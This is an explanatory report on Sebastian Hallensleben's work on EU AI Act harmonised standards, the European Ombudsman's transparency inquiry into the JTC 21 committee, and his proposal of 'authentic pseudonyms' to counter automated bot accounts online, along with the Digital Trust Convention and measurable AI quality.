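The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that most participants came from industry. It called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards and argued that far more experts on fundamental rights, consumers and workers were taking part than in other areas of product safety. It also stressed that the Commission would check every standard before listing it. This check is a limited safeguard, because the Commission can reject a text and advise on legal points but cannot rewrite the technical content.

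A year later the Commission described the membership differently, citing a JTC 21 questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission did not say how many people had responded. The two counts may also differ in how they treat consultants, some of whom could have described themselves as independent.

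Civil society has some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk management and conformity assessment, which wrote EN 18286. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. However, none of the three can vote on the finished drafts. The EU funds their work on standards, with annual averages ranging from 366,000 euros for ETUC to 1.65 million for Small Business Standards.

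Hallensleben agreed with part of the criticism. He said that large corporations usually had more resources than non-profit groups, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". He conceded that standards tend to prescribe processes, which makes results harder to enforce. A company could follow every step for detecting bias and still sell a biased system, a weakness that VDE SPEC 90012 shares. As for secrecy, he had published a dashboard of the committee's projects in autumn 2024, a step he called highly unusual for a standards committee.

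### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to have the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents published, and to ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September, according to her office's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025).

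The inquiry concerns the Commission because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. In January 2025 the Commission told the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or the way CEN and CENELEC produced them. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, found this hard to reconcile with the case law. The EU's Court of Justice had called for "detailed monitoring" of standards bodies in 2016 and ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked 13 questions and requested to inspect documents, including a list of the committee's members and their employers.

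In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process closely and said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. But it opposed opening up the drafting. It argued that drafts have no legal effect until the Official Journal lists the standard, so the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts or minutes, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said it did not know who employed the experts, because the internal platform shows only which national body appointed them.

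CEN and CENELEC pointed out in an annex that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

The campaigners had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must have no conflicts of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against requiring members to disclose them. The Commission's only comment on publishing the membership was that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

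In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and what it does to include more groups. She still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open, and asked for a meeting before 16 June.

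On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency around the development of the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). In a summary that appears to concern the same case, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and credited the Commission with taking concrete steps to hold standards bodies accountable and with meaningfully reviewing the finished texts. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, but most of the AI Act standards are still in draft, so greater openness could still affect them.

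## International advisory work and proposals on trust online

Hallensleben's work on AI standards began before JTC 21 existed. According to CEN-CENELEC, he said in Shanghai in July 2025 that it started with an IEC group on AI ethics, which he co-led with Tangli Liu of the China Electronics Standardization Institute. He also took on roles at the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe. In the same years he developed a proposal to stop automated fakes from drowning out real people online.

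### Roles at four international bodies

Hallensleben's best-documented role is at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. His 2022 slides list him as co-chair for classification and risk assessment in the OECD's network of AI experts. By 2023 he was co-chairing the network's work on AI risk and accountability. The network developed a framework that helps governments classify AI systems by their impact on public policy, and the OECD published it in 2022. The OECD's profile of him lists a February 2021 session on the draft among his videos, so he probably spoke there. It is unclear which parts of the framework, if any, he wrote.

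The Committee on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, drafted an international treaty on AI that opened for signature in September 2024. Hallensleben's slides list him as an "observer", while the OECD's 2023 speaker biography mentions only an unspecified role in a Council of Europe committee. Governments negotiated the text and observers had no vote, so his influence was probably small.

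There is less evidence about Hallensleben's role at UNESCO. His slides list him in a "UNESCO Expert Group on AI Ethics", and several biographies mention a role there, but none gives dates or tasks. It is unclear whether he worked on the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021.

The IEC group, SEG 10, was an evaluation group. IEC uses such groups to find out whether a new field needs standards, and other committees write them. The slides and Hallensleben's remarks in Shanghai both support his role as co-convenor, but he did not mention the group's recommendations in either.

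### The problem of automated fakes

Hallensleben set out his views on fakes most fully as chair of a working group at StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project on digital standards. He edited the group's findings, published as *Trust in the European digital space in the age of automated bots* (Hallensleben, 2022). The eight other members included Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the British House of Lords, and the philosopher Andreas Kaminski, whose research underlies the chapter on trust. The argument is therefore partly theirs, although Hallensleben described trust infrastructure as his own main subject in a profile at AI Commons.

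People spread propaganda and fake reviews online long before AI could help them, but the group worried that software could now do this work on a huge scale. Since 2018, almost anyone had been able to fabricate video and audio recordings. Other programs generated photographs of people who did not exist. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, could turn a list of product features into a set of similar reviews. One demonstration combined these abilities to create a LinkedIn-style profile with basic chat from a short prompt.

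With enough such accounts, a company could fake a product's popularity and a government could fake a political majority. People who see the fake majority may conclude that the mainstream media are biased against it. The group pointed out that a campaign also succeeds when people no longer know what to believe, even if it convinces no one of a particular lie.

The group accepted that these consequences had not yet appeared on a broad scale, but it wanted to start work because standards are slow to write and people need time to get used to new forms of identification. This was sensible given how fast the tools were improving. The group showed what the tools could do but offered no measurements of how far fakes had changed opinions or sales.

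### Why detection is not enough

Most countermeasures try to detect fakes. The group considered them useful but part of an "unwinnable arms race", since AI can learn to hide the traces it learns to find. Fact-checking takes too many resources to keep up with automated production. Teaching people to check their sources shifts the work to users who have little time and can share a fake with one click. In 2022 bots were still poor at long conversations, which might have revealed them, but the group correctly expected them to improve.

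The group's chapter on trust adds a more basic reason. People learn most of what they know from others and can check only a little of it. A detection tool does not remove this problem, because its users have to trust the tool and any people or other tools they use to check it. Anyone who dislikes a warning about disinformation can also claim that the warning itself is disinformation.

Trust between people depends on evidence, but also on having someone who vouches for a statement and can be blamed if it turns out to be false. People have to recognise that person from one occasion to the next, but don't need to know their name. The group concluded that trust online requires some form of identity.

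### Authentic pseudonyms

The group proposed "authentic pseudonyms". An authentic pseudonym is guaranteed to belong to a real person but does not reveal which one, and each person can have only one per platform. The group rejected compulsory verified real names, which would also keep out bots, because they would harm privacy and civil liberties, for example for whistleblowers and people under authoritarian governments. Ordinary anonymous accounts protect such people but leave them competing with bots for attention.

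German identity cards have had a suitable function since 2011. Suppose a reader comes across a post about a vaccine's side effects and wants to know who is behind it. With these cards, the system could work like this:

1. The author receives an identity card from the state, which has checked who she is.
2. When she joins the platform, it asks her card for a pseudonym. The card calculates a token, a string of characters specific to both her and the platform.
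3. The platform checks that no existing account has this token and opens one under a screen name of her choice.
4. She publishes her post, and the platform marks the account as belonging to a real person.
5. The reader sees the mark. He now knows that a person holds the account and has no other verified account there, but he doesn't know her name.

The card always produces the same token for the same platform, so if the platform bans the author for calling for violence, she can't come back with a new verified account. On another platform her card produces a different token, and nobody should be able to tell from the tokens that they belong to the same person.

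Knowing that the author is a doctor might help the reader judge whether the post is true, and a digital wallet could prove it. In the wallet system the group described, an issuer such as a university certifies a fact, the holder keeps the certificate on her phone, and a verifier confirms that it is valid. In the group's example, an online shop learns that a customer is old enough to buy something, but not her date of birth. A doctor could prove her qualification in the same way without giving her name.

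The group compared three bases for authentic pseudonyms as they stood in 2022:

| Basis | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| National identity card | Mature cryptography; users need to trust only the card's issuer | Function available only in Germany; many Europeans reluctant to use cards online |
| Digital identity wallet | No physical card needed; worldwide use possible | Competing systems; some need a trusted third party |
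| Account with a company such as Apple or Google, with a trustee in between | Very large number of existing users | Conflict with the companies' advertising business and European privacy policy |

### The Digital Trust Convention

The group recommended building coalitions with bodies such as the OECD. According to the OECD's *Rebuilding digital trust in the age of AI*, a session the OECD held on the subject at a ministerial meeting in December 2022 led to an international "Global Challenge" on trust and generative AI. VDE was one of the initiators. The first Digital Trust Convention followed at the OECD in Paris on 15 November 2024, with Hallensleben as programme chair and VDE among the co-hosts. Clement-Jones and Kaminski spoke there.

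The second convention took place in Montreal in November 2025. Mila's *Digital Trust Convention 2025* lists its guiding questions, including how to recognise real people online without compromising their privacy and how to give everyone a fair chance to be heard. These questions are close to the working group's slogan, "One Person, One Voice". Participants also worked towards a joint manifesto, and the convention's shared vision appeared as the Montreal Memorandum.

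In the OECD's *The Digital Trust Convention*, the organisers wrote that the 2024 event had "validated the analysis" of the threat. One of the analysis's main proponents led the event, so it was not an independent test, though the programme included critics. At the third convention, scheduled for 4 December 2026 in Paris, the organisers planned to turn to practical projects, including digital identities for people and credentials for AI agents.

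### Privacy, exclusion, adoption and control

At the 2024 convention, Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a co-host, warned against embedding legal identity in the metadata of online content. In the World Privacy Forum's *Remarks of Pam Dixon at the First Digital Trust Convention*, she argued that governments often make legal identity mandatory and that there are good reasons to limit its other uses. She said her criticism did not cover identifying account holders, so it does not apply directly to authentic pseudonyms. But Hallensleben's group also called for standards to connect information to its originator. If those standards relied on legal identity, they would come much closer to what Dixon opposed.

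Dixon saw promise in analysing behaviour to find networks of coordinated accounts, which requires no identity documents. Hallensleben's group had judged that such methods were losing the arms race. Their disagreement depends largely on whether coordinated bots will continue to leave detectable patterns. Hallensleben does not appear to have replied to her publicly. To protect privacy, his group relied on a separate token for each platform. This prevents platforms from matching accounts by their tokens, but an author's writing style or personal details could still identify her.

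People without recognised documents would be worse off. The group asked how to include the large part of the world's population whose life events nobody records, but had no solution. Dixon made the related point that countries outside the global north may need different systems and should not simply have to accept standards that others make. The group presented lasting bans as a benefit, but these could also exclude people, since someone banned by mistake would have no second chance and the group proposed no appeal procedure.

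Adoption depends on platforms as well as users. A platform loses everyone who can't or won't get an authentic pseudonym if it requires one, but still has bots if it makes them optional. The group suggested starting with pilots in areas such as product reviews, petitions and public consultations. These are good places to start because duplicate votes and reviews do obvious damage there and organisers have a reason to prevent them.

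The group wanted governments to take responsibility for the infrastructure, as they do for passports. In the wallet system, an issuer knows what it has certified but not where the holder uses it. This limits surveillance, but a government could still refuse or revoke a credential, which is a serious risk in the authoritarian countries whose citizens the group wanted to protect. The group hoped wallets could work even where institutions are untrustworthy, but it left open how to reduce the need for trusted third parties.

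AI agents have made another gap in the proposal more important. A token proves that a person obtained the account, but not that she wrote its posts. She could let an agent write everything, or rent her account to a campaign. The group acknowledged that criminals could steal credentials but thought they could not steal enough to supply bots on a large scale. The limit of one account per person would still make mass campaigns more expensive. It would do less against organisations that employ real people to spread disinformation, a problem the group left open.

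### What has been built since

No major platform is known to have introduced authentic pseudonyms as the group defined them. The closest public infrastructure is the EU's digital identity wallet, which member states must offer under a 2024 law. The law allows for pseudonyms, but the group's proposal also limits each person to one per platform.

Other projects address parts of the problem. Cyberagentur's *Secure society* reports that Fraunhofer AISEC and the University of Passau presented the results of VeNIM, a German research project on an open system for verifying that images, video and audio are authentic, in November 2025. Such a system helps trace content but does not stop one person from running many accounts. On 8 December 2025, the EU and Canada signed a memorandum on digital credentials and trust services. The Canadian industry body DIACC welcomed it in its *Statement on Canada-EU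 Digital Credentials and Trust Services MOU* (2025). Neither VeNIM nor the memorandum has a known link to Hallensleben. He worked on trust infrastructure at KI Park, another of the convention's co-hosts, but the outcome is unclear.

### From compliance to measurable quality

Since joining Resaro, Hallensleben has increasingly argued that buyers need to know how well an AI system works. In Sifted's *Quality is key*, a 2025 discussion that Resaro republished, he said AI buyers had to rely only on the maker's claim that a product was great, safe and compliant, which nobody would do when buying a car. A purchasing department can ask several suppliers for proposals, but it needs common measures to compare them. As an example, he cited a Resaro project with Singapore's government to develop benchmarks for deepfake detection tools.

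His emphasis changed between his two speeches at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In July 2025 he concentrated on harmonised standards and the legal certainty they would give developers under the AI Act. A year later, according to CEN-CENELEC, he described a move "from regulatory alignment towards market empowerment". Standards had so far dealt mainly with trustworthiness, risk and compliance, and he expected the next phase to cover measurable quality, test methods and quality indicators for specific uses.

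Measuring quality would address the VDE label's reliance on process checks, which many AI standards share. Two hiring tools can both comply with the law while one makes far more mistakes. But good measures are hard to develop, and companies may optimise their products for the test. Buyers may also define quality differently from the people affected. An employer may want a fast hiring tool, while applicants need one that does not discriminate against them. Quality measures can therefore add to legal requirements but can't replace them.

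Hallensleben also has a commercial interest in this argument, because his employer, Resaro, sells independent testing of AI systems and would gain business if demand for measured quality grew. He had already promoted the idea before he took this job, at VDE in 2022, shortly before the founding of AIQ. CEN-CENELEC did not mention Resaro in its reports on either Shanghai speech.
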